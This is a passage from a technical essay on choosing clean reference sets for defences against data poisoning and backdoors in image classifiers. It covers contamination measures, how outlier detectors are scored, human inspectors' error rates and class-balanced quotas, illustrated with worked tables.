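The NCR is the share of the poison that gets into the base set, divided by the share of all the data that gets in. In the two-detector example, at the 1% budget, the NCR is about 257% for A and about 6% for B.

A base set can't be more than 100% poisoned, so the NCR can't exceed 1/*ε*. Both this maximum and the effect of a single mistake therefore depend on the attack's poison ratio. These are the values for a base set of 100 pictures from the affected class, using poison ratios from Zeng and colleagues' experiments.

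| Poisoned share of the class | NCR with one poisoned picture in 100 | Highest possible NCR |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1,000% |
| 16.7% | 6% | 600% |
| 20% | 5% | 500% |
| 33.3% | 3% | 300% |

Averaging NCR over several attacks can hide large differences between methods. If 10% of the training data is poisoned, a method that selects a pure base set against nine attacks and an entirely poisoned one against a tenth has an average NCR of 100%. Random selection has the same average, but its base set contains about 10% poison under every attack.

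The ceiling can also be used to check published figures. In a CIFAR-10 test by Zeng and colleagues, a detector reaches an NCR of exactly 1,000% against an attack that poisons 10% of the target class. That is the ceiling, so every picture it selected from that class was poisoned. The same table gives a mean NCR of 733% for an attack with 20% poison, where the highest possible value is 500%. Either the researchers used a different baseline for that entry or it contains an error.

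The choice of baseline matters when the base set has to be balanced across classes. In the running example, 1,000 pictures drawn at random from the whole dataset would include about 50 poisoned ones, or 5%. Drawing 100 at random from each class would include only about 33, or 3.3%, because the poisoned pictures are all in the dog class, which is larger than the others, and balancing reduces its share. Dividing 3.3% by 5% gives an NCR of about 67%, which looks better than chance even though the selection was random. The baseline has to be a random selection balanced in the same way, or the comparison has to be confined to the target class. Zeng and colleagues count only the selected pictures from the target class in their first comparison of detectors.

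The NCR is a good way to compare methods, but the actual number of poisoned pictures in the base set affects a defence that uses it. An NCR of 10% means one poisoned picture in 100 if a tenth of the class is poisoned, and more than three in 100 if a third is. Depending on the defence, either could be too many, so a paper should report the contamination as well.

### How researchers score outlier detectors

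Most measures in outlier detection focus on the top of the ranking because users generally want a small set of the highest-ranked objects to look at, as Campos, Zimek and colleagues observe in *On the evaluation of unsupervised outlier detection* (2016). They reviewed the common measures and tested 12 detectors based on nearest neighbours on variants of 23 datasets, in more than 1.3 million runs.

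The simplest measure is precision at *n*, the share of true outliers among the *n* highest scores. When *n* equals the true number of outliers, this is called R-precision. Precision at *n* can be very sensitive to *n*. Campos and colleagues imagine a dataset with ten outliers and a million normal points, in which a detector places the outliers at ranks 11 to 20. Its precision is zero at 10 and 50% at 20, although ranking ten outliers that high among a million points is an excellent result.

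Average precision reduces this sensitivity. It averages the precision at the rank of each true outlier. A related measure is the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall as the cut-off falls. *ADBench* (2022), an anomaly detection benchmark, uses this area to rank 14 unsupervised detectors on 57 datasets. The rankings vary greatly between datasets. COPOD, for example, comes first on a breast cancer dataset with a score of 99.4% and last on the image dataset ALOI with 3.6%.

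Those two scores are not directly comparable, because a random ranking scores roughly the share of outliers in the data. Campos and colleagues list a version of ALOI in which 1,508 of 50,000 images are outliers, about 3%. If the benchmark's version is similar, COPOD was barely better than chance on ALOI.

According to Campos and colleagues, the AUC is the most popular measure. It needs no adjustment for chance, because a random ranking has an expected AUC of 0.5 whatever the share of outliers. Unlike precision at *n*, it covers the whole ranking, including the clean end, but it gives that end very little weight because a base set is a small part of the ranking.

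An extreme case shows how little these measures depend on the lowest scores. Suppose that 5,000 of 50,000 pictures are poisoned, and that a detector ranks 4,900 of them highest, then all 45,000 clean pictures, then the remaining 100 poisoned pictures. Its results on these measures are as follows.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| AUC | 0.98 |
| Average precision | 98% |
| R-precision | 98% |
| Contamination of the lowest 1,000 | 10%, equal to chance |
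| Contamination of the lowest 100 | 100% |

Almost any benchmark would rate this detector as outstanding, and it would be outstanding for removing poisoned pictures. But a defender who used it to choose 100 pictures as clean would get only poisoned ones.

### Measures that would suit sifting

The most direct measure for sifting is the fraction of poisoned examples among the *k* with the lowest outlier scores. Precision at *n* is the equivalent measure for the highest scores, and both can change a lot with a small change in the cutoff. Reporting the fraction at several budgets would help, and would also reveal detectors like A, whose selections become more contaminated as they get smaller.

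This measure can be adjusted for chance in the way that Campos and colleagues recommend for precision at *n*. They take the difference between the observed value and the value expected from a random ranking, and divide it by the difference between the best possible value and the expected one. For a base set, the observed purity is 1 − *c*, the expected purity is 1 − *ε*, and the best possible purity is 1, provided there are enough clean points to fill the set. The adjusted purity is therefore

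[(1 − *c*) − (1 − *ε*)]/[1 − (1 − *ε*)] = (*ε* − *c*)/*ε* = 1 − *c*/*ε*.

That equals one minus the NCR when the NCR is written as a fraction. The NCR is therefore equivalent to a standard correction from outlier detection, although Zeng and colleagues introduced it for a new problem.

Another option is a partial AUC, the area under one section of the ROC curve. Researchers normally use it for the left side of the plot. *A new concordant partial AUC and partial c statistic for imbalanced data* describes it as a way to avoid the region of high false positives on the right, which may be irrelevant or clinically unacceptable. For sifting, however, we need the region on the right. *pROC*, a software package for ROC analysis, can calculate the area under any section of the curve and rescale it so that a perfect detector scores 1 and a random one 0.5.

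Detectors A and B both have a full AUC of 0.75. If we restrict the area to false positive rates between 90% and 100%, which covers only cut-offs that leave at most a tenth of the clean points unflagged, A scores about 0.45 and B about 0.95. This partial area is less sensitive than contamination at one value of *k* because it averages over a range of budgets, but the averaging can also hide a problem at the smallest budgets. A's 0.45 is only slightly worse than chance, yet its lowest-scoring 0.1% of points is 71% poisoned.

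The strictest measure is the largest pure prefix, the number of points we can take from the clean end before reaching the first poisoned one. A base set of that size or smaller, taken from the clean end, contains no poison. In a dataset of 50,000 pictures with 10% poison, the median for detector B is about 160 pictures. For detector A it is zero, because the lowest score almost always belongs to a poisoned picture. The drawback is that the result depends on a single point. If a poisoned picture gets the lowest score by chance, the prefix is zero even if the next 10,000 pictures are clean, so a researcher would need to repeat the experiment many times and report the spread.

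Hughes discusses the predictive ROC curve, which plots the positive predictive value against one minus the negative predictive value at every cut-off. Here, these are the precision of the removal list and the contamination of the kept set, so one plot covers both outlier removal and clean-data selection. A hook that is hardly visible on an ordinary ROC curve is more pronounced on this one.

All of these measures require knowing which points are poisoned. Campos and colleagues found only one published measure for evaluating an outlier ranking without such labels, and it required a great deal of computation. A researcher who planted the poison has the labels, but a defender facing a real attack doesn't, so they can't calculate the contamination of the base set they selected.

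## How pure a base set must be, and whether people can check it

A defender who can't calculate a base set's contamination at least needs to know how much contamination a defence can tolerate. Researchers usually report how such defences perform with completely clean base sets. Zeng and colleagues measured the tolerance of five published defences by putting known poisoned examples into their base sets.

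### Five defences with contaminated base sets

MNIST consists of handwritten digits, and GTSRB consists of photographs of traffic signs. The last column gives the result of guessing for the two detectors and the result of using no defence for the other three methods.

| Defence | Base set | Measure | Clean base set | Contaminated base set | Guessing or no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector (finds poisoned images) | 100 from CIFAR-10 | Poisoned images caught | 99.95% | 3.11% with 1 poisoned | 50% |
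| MNTD (finds backdoored models) | 1,000 from MNIST | AUC | 99.92% | 62.78% with 10 poisoned | 50% |
| I-BAU (removes backdoors) | 1,000 from GTSRB | ASR, lower is better | 12.58% | 81.82% with 8 poisoned | 97.4% |
| Neural Cleanse (removes backdoors) | 1,000 from GTSRB | ASR, lower is better | 18.83% | 62.67% with 30 poisoned | 97.4% |
| MW-Net (trains despite wrong labels) | 100 from CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 91.18% | 81.84% with 20 mislabelled | 69.99% |

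Zeng and colleagues summarise these results by saying that performance deteriorates dramatically with less than 1% poison in the base set, and Han and colleagues repeat the claim for all five defences. Strictly, only the I-BAU result, at 0.8% poison, fits the claim. The frequency detector and MNTD failed at exactly 1%, Neural Cleanse had 3% and MW-Net had 20%.

MW-Net depends less on a pure base set than the other defences do. It raised accuracy over training with no defence by about 21 percentage points with a clean base set, and by about 12 when 20 of every 100 labels in the base set were wrong. The attacker in this test had mislabelled 20% of the training data at random, so a randomly selected base set would also have 20% wrong labels on average. Against this attack, a defender could therefore get more than half of MW-Net's benefit by choosing the base set at random. By the same calculation,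 Neural Cleanse kept 44% of its benefit, MNTD 26% and I-BAU 18%.

Zeng and colleagues attribute the difference between the two backdoor removers to how they use the base set. I-BAU stamps its reconstructed trigger onto fewer pictures than Neural Cleanse does, so a few poisoned pictures, which have the opposite effect on the model, can more easily outweigh the stamped ones. The other results also have plausible explanations. A poisoned picture in the frequency detector's base set is an example of the trigger marked as clean. Random wrong labels have no common direction, so their effects on MW-Net may partly cancel out.

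The 3.11% recall needs some caution, partly because the comparison doesn't include the share of clean pictures that the detector flagged. In a later experiment, Zeng and colleagues gave the same detector a base set drawn at random from data with 5% poison. Such a set would normally include several poisoned pictures, yet the detector caught 44.88% of the BadNets images. It is unclear why several poisoned pictures would do less damage than one. The two set-ups evidently differed, since the detector caught only 89.27% in the later experiment even with a clean base set. Zeng and colleagues also tried only one level of contamination for each defence in the main test, so we can't tell from the results where each defence starts to fail.

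A percentage of the whole base set can also understate the contamination of the target class. If the frequency detector's 100 pictures were balanced over the ten classes of CIFAR-10, only ten came from the target class, so the one poisoned picture made up 10% of them. In the running example, where a third of the dog class is poisoned, 10% contamination among the selected dogs is an NCR of 30%. A sifting method could therefore do much better than chance and still produce a base set that disables the detector.

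### How small a base set can be

A very small base set would be easier to keep pure, but the size a defence needs depends on how it uses the pictures.

Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020), in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, look for a backdoor in a finished classifier. For every ordered pair of classes, they search for the smallest pixel change that makes the classifier assign at least 80% of the clean pictures in one class to the other. A backdoor makes this change unusually small for the pair that the attacker chose. With 100 clean pictures for each class of CIFAR-10, the basic version of the method correctly identified at least 23 of 25 classifiers in each of three backdoored groups and raised no false alarms on 25 clean classifiers.

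The clean pictures came from a held-out test set, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of contamination. The design still suggests some tolerance for it, because a standard backdoor puts its poisoned pictures in the target class, while the search that reveals the backdoor starts from pictures in the source class. The source-class pictures would be clean even in a base set sifted from the poisoned data.

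For SCR, the detector that rebuilds suspect pictures' features from clean ones, Yang and colleagues tried between 3 and 50 clean pictures per class. Very small sets made detection worse, and recall levelled off at around 30, the default. Part of the reason is the way the method sets its cut-off. In a suspicious class, it gives each picture a score for how far its features deviate in the direction that many pictures in the class share. It then flags scores above

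*m* + *t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*n*),

where *n* is the number of clean pictures in the class, *m* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of their scores, and *t* is a multiplier from Student's *t*-distribution that allows for the uncertainty of a small sample. At the 1% significance level used by Yang and colleagues, the cut-off is about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean with 30 clean pictures, but 8 with only three. Poisoned pictures have to look far more extreme to be above the second cut-off.

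A poisoned picture among the 30 would probably have a high score, which would raise the cut-off. The method could also use it to rebuild the trigger in other poisoned pictures, which would leave little deviation to detect. Yang and colleagues tested only clean references, so the size of either effect is unknown.

Requiring 30 pictures per class also becomes harder to meet when there are many classes. The total is 300 pictures for CIFAR-10 but 3,000 for CIFAR-100, where a sifting method would have to find 6% of every class. Some defences need more. De-Pois, which Han and colleagues mention, assumes by default that the defender has verified 20% of the training data, or 10,000 pictures on CIFAR-10. When the clean share falls towards 0.5%, De-Pois's accuracy drops from about 0.9 to 0.7.

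### Drawing a base set from what removal leaves

Suppose that a defender runs an ordinary outlier detector, deletes what it flags, and draws a base set at random from the rest. In an earlier example, a detector with 90% recall flagged 500 of 5,000 pictures and left 4,500, of which 50 were poisoned. Each of those 50 has a 100 in 4,500 chance of being in a base set of 100. The chance that none of them is in it is about

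(1 − 100/4,500)⁵⁰ ≈ 32%.

So about two times in three, the base set would contain at least one poisoned picture, and one was enough to disable the frequency detector. For a 95% chance of a pure base set, the detector could miss at most two of the original 500 poisoned pictures, a recall of at least 99.6%. For a base set of 1,000, even one missed picture would be too many, because it would have a 22% chance of being selected.

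A better ranking can help here, since the defender can take the pictures with the lowest scores instead of drawing at random. But a defender who trains the final model on all 4,500 pictures includes all 50 poisoned ones, wherever they rank, so recall at the removal cut-off matters directly.

A small number of poisoned pictures can be enough for an attack. Zeng and colleagues cite a clean-label backdoor that works on Tiny ImageNet with 0.05% poison, or 50 of 100,000 training pictures. *End-to-End Anti-Backdoor Learning on Images and Time Series* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports a noticeable rise in ASR when fewer than five poisoned pictures got into the part of the data that its method treated as clean. That part made up between 50% and 90% of CIFAR-10, far more than a small base set, so five pictures were at most 0.02% of it.

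They don't say how large the rise was, and their other results suggest that a noticeable rise can be far short of a successful attack. Their method, E2ABL, adds a second output to the early layers of the network. This output quickly learns the backdoor and is used to separate suspicious pictures from the rest. Against an attack called Dynamic, which poisoned 5,000 pictures, the suspicious part contained 94.4% of the poison, so about 280 poisoned pictures were outside it. The finished model had an ASR of 12%, compared with 100% without a defence. But E2ABL also corrects the labels of the most suspicious pictures and trains on them, which works against the backdoor, so it is difficult to isolate the effect of the missed pictures.

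Yang and colleagues provide a simpler test, since they delete the flagged pictures and retrain from scratch. Against BadNets with 500 poisoned pictures in CIFAR-10, their detector had a recall of 98.2%, so it missed nine, which were too few to keep the backdoor working. The average ASR after retraining was 0.54% over the CIFAR-10 attacks. If that average covers all twelve attacks in their main comparison, the ASR for BadNets was at most about 6.5%, even if every other attack failed completely.

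The number of poisoned pictures left in the data doesn't always predict how often an attack succeeds. Han and colleagues tested defences against gradient matching, a clean-label attack in which training on the poisoned pictures pushes the model towards misclassifying one chosen test picture. Their own method, SAGE, and another defence, EPIC, both reduced the ASR from 95% to 5%, or one success in 20 trials. SAGE left about 20 of the 500 poisoned pictures in the data, while EPIC left about 440. EPIC may have changed the training so much that the remaining poison no longer had the intended effect, but it also discarded 40% of the whole dataset, including much clean data.

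In the same experiments, Han and colleagues used META-SIFT, which Zeng and colleagues designed to find clean pictures, to remove poisoned ones. They discarded the 1,000 pictures it ranked as least clean. On CIFAR-10, this caught at most 105 of the 500 poisoned pictures on average, a recall of 21%. Because META-SIFT is designed to find clean pictures, its poor recall of poisoned ones is weak evidence about how pure its base sets are.

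### What professional inspectors missed

The defender could also have people check the pictures. Zeng and colleagues recruited 48 professional inspectors from three data-labelling companies to test how well this works. They made 16 poisoned datasets from CIFAR-10, each using a different attack and containing 1,000 pictures, 10% of them poisoned. Three inspectors checked each dataset, and nobody saw more than one. The inspectors saw each picture with its label and decided whether the picture was clean and matched the label.

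They wrongly rejected 9.13% of the clean pictures. How much poison they missed depended on what the attacker had changed. If we apply that 9.13% rejection rate to all three kinds of attack, the accepted pictures are contaminated as follows.

| What the attacker changed | Attacks tested | Poisoned pictures missed | Contamination of the accepted set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 1 | 8.3% | 1.0% |
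| Picture and label | 10 | 10.8% | 1.3% |
| Picture only | 5 | Over 86% | About 9.5% |

For example, the inspectors of a dataset with flipped labels would on average accept 818 of the 900 clean pictures and 8 of the 100 poisoned ones, so 1.0% of the 826 accepted pictures would be poisoned.

People are good at noticing that a picture of a truck has the label "dog". They can reject the picture without recognising the trigger, which is why they did almost as well on standard backdoors as on label flipping. Attacks that change only the picture leave no wrong label to notice. One version of the Narcissus backdoor alters each colour value by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. The inspectors caught fewer than 14% of these poisoned pictures while rejecting about 9% of the clean ones, which is only slightly better than chance. Most of the automated methods Zeng and colleagues tried did better than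 people on this kind of attack.

An accepted set with 1% contamination is not pure enough for the frequency detector or MNTD, which both failed at that level. If a defender drew 100 pictures from a large accepted set with this much contamination, the resulting base set would be pure only about 36% of the time. For attacks that change both picture and label, it would be pure 27% of the time.

The contamination would also be higher if the original data contained more poison. In the running example, 33% of the dog class is poisoned. If inspectors missed 10.8% of that poison and rejected 9.13% of the genuine dogs, about 5.6% of the pictures they accepted would still be poisoned.

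The decimal places in these rates overstate their certainty. The label-only figure comes from one attack and three inspectors, who judged 300 poisoned examples and missed 25. CIFAR-10 pictures are also only 32 pixels wide, and some are hard to recognise even unaltered. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one dataset and leave the effect of resolution to future work. Larger pictures would probably make wrong labels easier to spot, but it is less clear that they would help people notice faint changes to correctly labelled pictures.

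### Why a smaller selection doesn't make verdicts purer

A defender with a good outlier score can often get a purer base set by selecting fewer pictures, but this doesn't work when people inspect the pictures instead. Zeng and colleagues observe that people judge each picture separately, so the precision of human inspection is the same at every selection budget.

This is because a yes-or-no verdict doesn't rank the accepted pictures. If 1% of them are poisoned, a random 100 of them will on average be 1% poisoned, and so will a random 10. An inspector is a single point on the ROC plot, and choosing at random among the accepted pictures moves the defender along the straight line from that point to the upper right corner. The negative likelihood ratio *L* is the slope of that line, so it stays the same. *L* is about 0.09 for label flipping but about 0.95 for picture-only attacks, and a value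 of 1 would mean that the inspection made no difference.

A smaller budget reduces the inspection work. At the acceptance rate in the label-flipping test, an inspector would need to look at about 121 pictures to accept 100.

To improve purity, the defender needs more information about each picture. Inspectors could grade their confidence instead of answering yes or no, which would produce a ranking. Alternatively, the defender could accept only pictures that three inspectors all approve. If the inspectors made mistakes independently, all three would miss a given flipped label only about 0.06% of the time. They would still all approve about 75% of the clean pictures, so the contamination of the accepted set would fall from 1.0% to about 0.01%.

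Different people's mistakes are unlikely to be independent, since a blurred cat that looks like a dog to one person will often look like a dog to another. Zeng and colleagues collected three verdicts on each picture but report only averages, so the benefit of requiring a unanimous vote is unknown. For attacks that change only the picture, the accepted set would be about 8.6% poisoned even if the mistakes were independent.

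### How many checks can certify a base set

Another possibility is to select the base set automatically and have an expert check a random sample of it. Suppose for now that the expert never makes a mistake. If a share *c* of a large set is poisoned, the chance that *n* random checks find no poison is (1 − *c*)ⁿ. When this chance is below 5%, the defender can rule out that level of contamination with 95% confidence. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, the limit is roughly

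*c* = 3/*n*.

This is the rule of three. It gives the following limits.

| Checks that find no poison | Contamination could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A base set is often smaller than the number of checks the rule requires. The defender then has to check a large part of it, but learns a little more from each check than the rule assumes. A 95% chance of finding one poisoned picture among 100 requires checking 95 of them. For a base set of 1,000 with 8 poisoned pictures, as in the I-BAU test, about 310 checks give the same chance of finding at least one.

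Spreading the checks over the classes also leaves few checks for each class. If the expert checks 300 pictures from a balanced base set of 1,000, only 30 of them will be dogs. Finding no poison among those 30 cannot rule out 8 poisoned pictures among the 100 dogs.

Real inspectors miss some of the poison. If they catch a share *q* of it, the limit becomes roughly 3/(*qn*). For label flipping, *q* is about 0.92, which barely changes the limit. For picture-only attacks, *q* is at most 0.14, so 300 checks without a find would still allow contamination of about 7%. The inspectors would also reject about 27 of 300 clean pictures, and someone would have to examine each of those more carefully.

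Han and colleagues instead have the defender verify very few examples thoroughly. Their default set for CIFAR-10 has only 22 pictures: two clean ones from each class and two that an expert has confirmed as poisoned. Their method, SAGE, compares every other training picture with these 22, using features from a network trained on a different dataset. It calculates a weighted average in which each poisoned example counts as 1, each clean one counts as 0, and the most similar examples get the most weight. It removes the picture if the average is at least 0.5.

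Against three attacks that each target a single test image, this method found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images on average and discarded no more than 2% of the training data. It did less well against clean-label backdoors. The attack success rate fell from 91% to 13% for Narcissus, but only from 94% to 46% for Wicked-Blended.

Balancing the verified pictures across classes mattered more than how many there were. SAGE wrongly removed about 200 clean pictures when the verified pictures were balanced, and 1,500 to 2,200 when Han and colleagues chose them without regard to class.

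However, the figure of 22 does not include the work of finding the two poisoned examples. In these experiments, 1% of the training data was poisoned, so an expert checking pictures at random would need to examine 200 on average to find two. By then, the expert would also have verified 198 clean pictures, nearly twice as many as the frequency detector needs. The small set saves work mainly when the defender already has a lead, such as an earlier incident that exposed some of the poison.

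## Turning outlier scores into a class-balanced subset

A defender with no verified examples must rely on the outlier scores. Zeng and colleagues select the same number of pictures from each class, choosing those with the lowest scores in that class, rather than the *k* pictures with the lowest scores in the whole dataset.

### The procedure

With *C* classes and a selection budget of *k*, the steps are:

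1. Calculate the outlier score of every example.
2. Group the examples by the label they have in the dataset.
3. Sort each group from the lowest score to the highest.
4. Take the first *q* = *k*/*C* examples from each group. This number is the quota.
5. Combine them into the base set.

For a base set of 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, the quota is 100 images per class. Some methods, such as META-SIFT, give high scores to images that look clean, and the defender fills each class's quota with its highest-scoring images. META-SIFT uses a single small network to weight all the images without regard to class, and the classes are balanced only during this final selection.

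The defender groups images by their labels in the dataset because the true labels are unknown. A truck that an attacker has relabelled "dog" is therefore ranked against dogs. This helps if the scoring method can detect that a truck is unusual among dogs, but it also puts all the poison from a standard backdoor attack in one group, as candidates for the same 100 places.

Sorting within classes is necessary because the same score can mean different things in different classes. Suppose the score is a picture's distance from the average of its class, and there are ten classes of 5,000 pictures. In nine classes, the distances have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1. The tenth class is more varied, with a mean of 14 and a standard deviation of 2. If all the distances follow normal distributions, the 1,000 lowest scores include about 110 pictures from each of the nine classes and only 7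 from the tenth. The tenth class contributes so few because its distances are generally longer, and those 7 pictures are no cleaner than the others.

Seven pictures would be too few for many defences. SCR uses 30 clean pictures per class by default and can't properly check a class that the base set leaves out. The backdoor search by Xiang and colleagues would miss a backdoor whose source class was absent.

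### What balancing does to contamination

In the running example, balancing lowers the overall contamination of a random selection from 5% to 3.3%. The table shows these figures alongside the contamination of the target class. It also includes the earlier CIFAR-100 example, where 2,500 poisoned pictures are added to a class of 500. Each selection has 1,000 pictures.

| Random selection | Pictures from the target class | Poisoned pictures | Contamination of the base set | Contamination of the target class |
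|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, from the whole dataset | 150 | 50 | 5% | 33% |
| CIFAR-10, 100 per class | 100 | 33 | 3.3% | 33% |
| CIFAR-100, 10 per class | 10 | 8 | 0.8% | 83% |

If every class has the same quota and only one class is targeted, the overall contamination rate is the target class's rate divided by the number of classes. In the CIFAR-100 example, the base set is over 99% clean, but most of its target-class pictures are poisoned, so a defence that used it to judge that class would compare suspect pictures mostly with poisoned ones.

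Researchers therefore need to report purity for the target class as well as overall. In the running example, random selection has a purity of 66.7% when Zeng and colleagues count only the target class. Counting all 1,000 pictures would have raised it to 96.7% and made the differences between detectors much smaller.

### Unequal classes

Equal quotas are natural for CIFAR-10, where the classes are all the same size. GTSRB has 39,209 pictures of traffic signs in 43 classes of different sizes, and PubFig has 12,454 photographs of 83 celebrities. Zeng and colleagues kept the original class proportions for both, so a class with *n* of the *N* pictures has a quota of *kn*/*N*. A base set of 1,000 takes about 2.6% of each GTSRB class and 8% of each PubFig class, an average of 12 pictures per person.

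A drawback is that *n* includes the poison, so the defender takes more pictures from a class when an attacker adds more poison to it. In the running example, the enlarged dog class has a proportional quota of 150 instead of 100.

A third rule sets a minimum for every class and divides the rest of the budget among the classes in proportion to their size. To compare the rules, suppose that one class has 6,000 pictures and nine others have 60 each, and that an attacker moves 18 poisoned pictures into one of the ten classes. The defender wants a base set of 200 pictures and draws at random within each class.

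| Rule | Quota for the large class | Quota for each small class | Expected poison if the large class is the target | Expected poison if a small class is the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal quotas | 20 | 20 | 0.06 | 4.6 |
| Proportional quotas | About 182 | About 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| At least 10 per class | 110 | 10 | 0.3 | 2.3 |

Equal quotas are riskiest when the attacker targets a small class, because the defender must take 20 pictures from a class in which 18 poisoned pictures make up almost a quarter. Proportional quotas limit that risk but leave only two pictures per small class, too few for SCR. The right minimum depends on the defence. If it needs 30 clean pictures of every class, the defender has to find 30 even in a class of 60.

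The class sizes in this example are similar to those in an MNIST experiment in *RPP* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study of backdoors in unbalanced data. The attacker relabels pictures from the small classes as the large class. For a fixed number of poisoned pictures, the attack succeeded more often as the classes became more unequal. The researchers attribute this to the model's existing bias towards the large class.

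They also tested three published detectors of poisoned data, AC, ASSET and SCALE-UP. The table gives the share of poison each detector caught and the share of clean data it flagged, with the resulting negative likelihood ratio *L* in brackets. A lower *L* is better for sifting, and an *L* of 1 is no better than chance.

| Largest class ÷ smallest | AC | ASSET | SCALE-UP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61.8%, 10.4% (0.43) | 88.1%, 38.0% (0.19) | 98.9%, 17.5% (0.01) |
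| 10 | 57.2%, 8.9% (0.47) | 97.5%, 53.1% (0.05) | 100%, 56.8% (0) |
| 100 | 31.5%, 0.8% (0.69) | 33.3%, 52.7% (1.41) | 100%, 84.3% (0) |
| 200 | 0.1%, 0.1% (1.00) | 0.0%, 0.0% (1.00) | 0.1%, 0.2% (1.00) |

Lin and colleagues conclude that the detectors deteriorate because they rely on class statistics, clusters or global thresholds, which the large class dominates. That is a fair reading of the table for removal, but SCALE-UP is still excellent for sifting at a ratio of 100. Although it flags 84% of the clean data, the remaining 16% contains no poison, to the nearest 0.1%. However, the large class holds over 90% of the data at that ratio, so all the unflagged pictures could come from it. The defender can't tell from the two rates whether any small class survived, and can't fill the quotas without those classes.

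At a ratio of 200, all three detectors flag almost nothing. Three different methods are unlikely to fail so completely at the same point by coincidence, so something else about that setting may be partly responsible.

Lin and colleagues' own detector does not use class statistics. It adds random noise to a picture several times, records the largest change in any class probability each time, and averages these changes. This average should be small for a poisoned picture because the trigger still determines the prediction. The detector flags pictures whose average is at or below a threshold. Setting the threshold requires clean calibration pictures, so the detector as designed cannot supply a defender's first base set. Without the threshold, a defender needs no clean pictures and could rank suspect pictures by their averages and keep those with the highest, but this might fill the base set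 with pictures that are hard for the model to classify.

### The case against balance

*Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* deliberately avoids class-balanced selection to reduce the chance of taking poison from the target class, because a quota requires a fixed number of pictures from every class, however suspicious they look. With a single ranking of the whole dataset, a class with many suspicious pictures contributes fewer.

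This makes more sense for the paper's purpose than for a small base set. The paper's method keeps around 55% of CIFAR-10 and trains the final model on that subset. At that size, equal quotas would require about 2,750 pictures labelled "dog" in the running example. The other nine classes have 42,500 clean pictures, more than enough to fill the selection, so a defender could leave out almost all the pictures labelled "dog", but the final model would then learn very little about dogs.

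In the paper's experiments, the mix of classes in the selected data stayed much the same from one attack to another, and accuracy varied across classes much as it did for a model trained on all the clean data. On GTSRB, the two classes that were hardest for the ordinary model did as well or better after selection. These are good results for unbalanced selection, but they also suggest that it didn't shift the selection very far away from the target class. If an attack barely changes how many pictures each class supplies, the freedom to take fewer from one class can't be helping much.

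The selected data was between 0% and 0.54% poisoned, depending on the attack. The highest figure was for Adaptive Blend, an attack designed to be hard to detect. It represents about 150 poisoned pictures, all labeled as the target class. If that class supplied a tenth of the selection, about 5% of its pictures were poisoned. This level of poisoning was tolerable for training, since a model trained on the selection had an ASR of 5.7%. It might have been too high for a base set for the frequency detector, which failed with one poisoned picture in 100.

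### When a quota forces poison in

A class's quota is safe if it is no larger than the largest pure prefix of that class's ranking. A larger quota forces the defender to take at least one poisoned picture, even if other classes have thousands of clean ones.

Zeng and colleagues measured this limit on CIFAR-10 with BadNets and 5% poison, the setting of the running example. META-SIFT trains several copies of its scoring model, called Sifters, and averages their weights.

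| Ranking | Largest pure quota per class | Largest pure balanced base set |
|---|---|---|
| Random order (expected) | 2 | 20 |
| Five older outlier detectors | 6 to 12 | 60 to 120 |
| META-SIFT with one Sifter | 155 | 1,550 |
| META-SIFT with five Sifters | 517 | 5,170 |
| META-SIFT with ten Sifters | 533 | 5,330 |

The random figure is about two because, when 5,000 clean and 2,500 poisoned pictures are in random order, an average of 5,000/2,501 clean pictures come before the first poisoned one.

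With five Sifters, a quota of 100 per class is well within the limit, so balancing a base set of 1,000 does not reduce its purity. A quota of 2,750 would be more than five times the limit. This difference in quota largely settles the disagreement about balance, since one side wants a small reference set and the other wants enough data to train a model. With the older detectors, even a quota of 30 would bring in poison.

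The limit also depends on the attack. On GTSRB, META-SIFT could select about 4,000 clean images when the attacker had flipped labels, but against the Narcissus backdoor, which leaves labels unchanged, its precision stayed high only up to about 2,000.

In a very small class, even a perfect ranking may not keep out all the poison. If a class has 60 clean and 18 poisoned pictures, a quota of 70 must include at least 10 poisoned ones. A defender who isn't sure how much poison there is can set the minimum at what the defence needs and leave the rest of the budget unused.

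### A clean set can be too narrow

Quotas ensure that every class is present, but not that the pictures within a class are varied. Many outlier scores are low for pictures that are close to others or to the class average. The 100 lowest-scoring dog pictures may therefore be near-duplicates, such as brown dogs facing the camera on grass, and a defence would have no clean example of a white dog running.

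To find out whether this matters, we need base sets that are equally clean but contain different pictures. Wu, Stein and colleagues (2023) compare such sets in *Learning to Select Pivotal Samples for Meta Re-weighting*. They study re-weighting, the kind of training that MW-Net uses, with a very small trusted set. In their experiments with wrong labels, they choose the trusted pictures from the training data and then correct the labels, so every trusted set is clean no matter how they chose it.

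Their own method starts from how the weights change. For each example, we can calculate a gradient, which describes how training on that example would change the model's parameters. A training example's weight changes quickly only if its gradient points in a similar direction to those of the trusted pictures, or in the opposite direction. If the gradients are unrelated, the weight hardly moves, and the training can't tell whether the example is good or bad. The researchers therefore look for the trusted set that maximises

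Σⱼ |Σᵢ ⟨*G*ⱼ, *G*ᵢ⟩|,

where *j* runs over the training examples, *i* runs over the trusted ones, *G* collects an example's gradients during training, and ⟨ , ⟩ is the inner product, which is large when two gradients are strong and aligned. Checking every possible set would take far too long, so they use an approximation that amounts to clustering the gradients and choosing the picture nearest the centre of each cluster.

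The following table shows the model's accuracy when 60% of the training labels were noisy, with each wrong label following a fixed rule, such as turning every affected 0 into a 1.

| Dataset | Trusted pictures | Random choice | Most certain pictures | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 20 | 85.7% | 81.8% | 94.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 76.0% | 70.8% | 80.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 45.3% | 47.1% | 53.1% |
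| ImageNet-10 | 50 | 59.8% | 58.2% | 63.7% |

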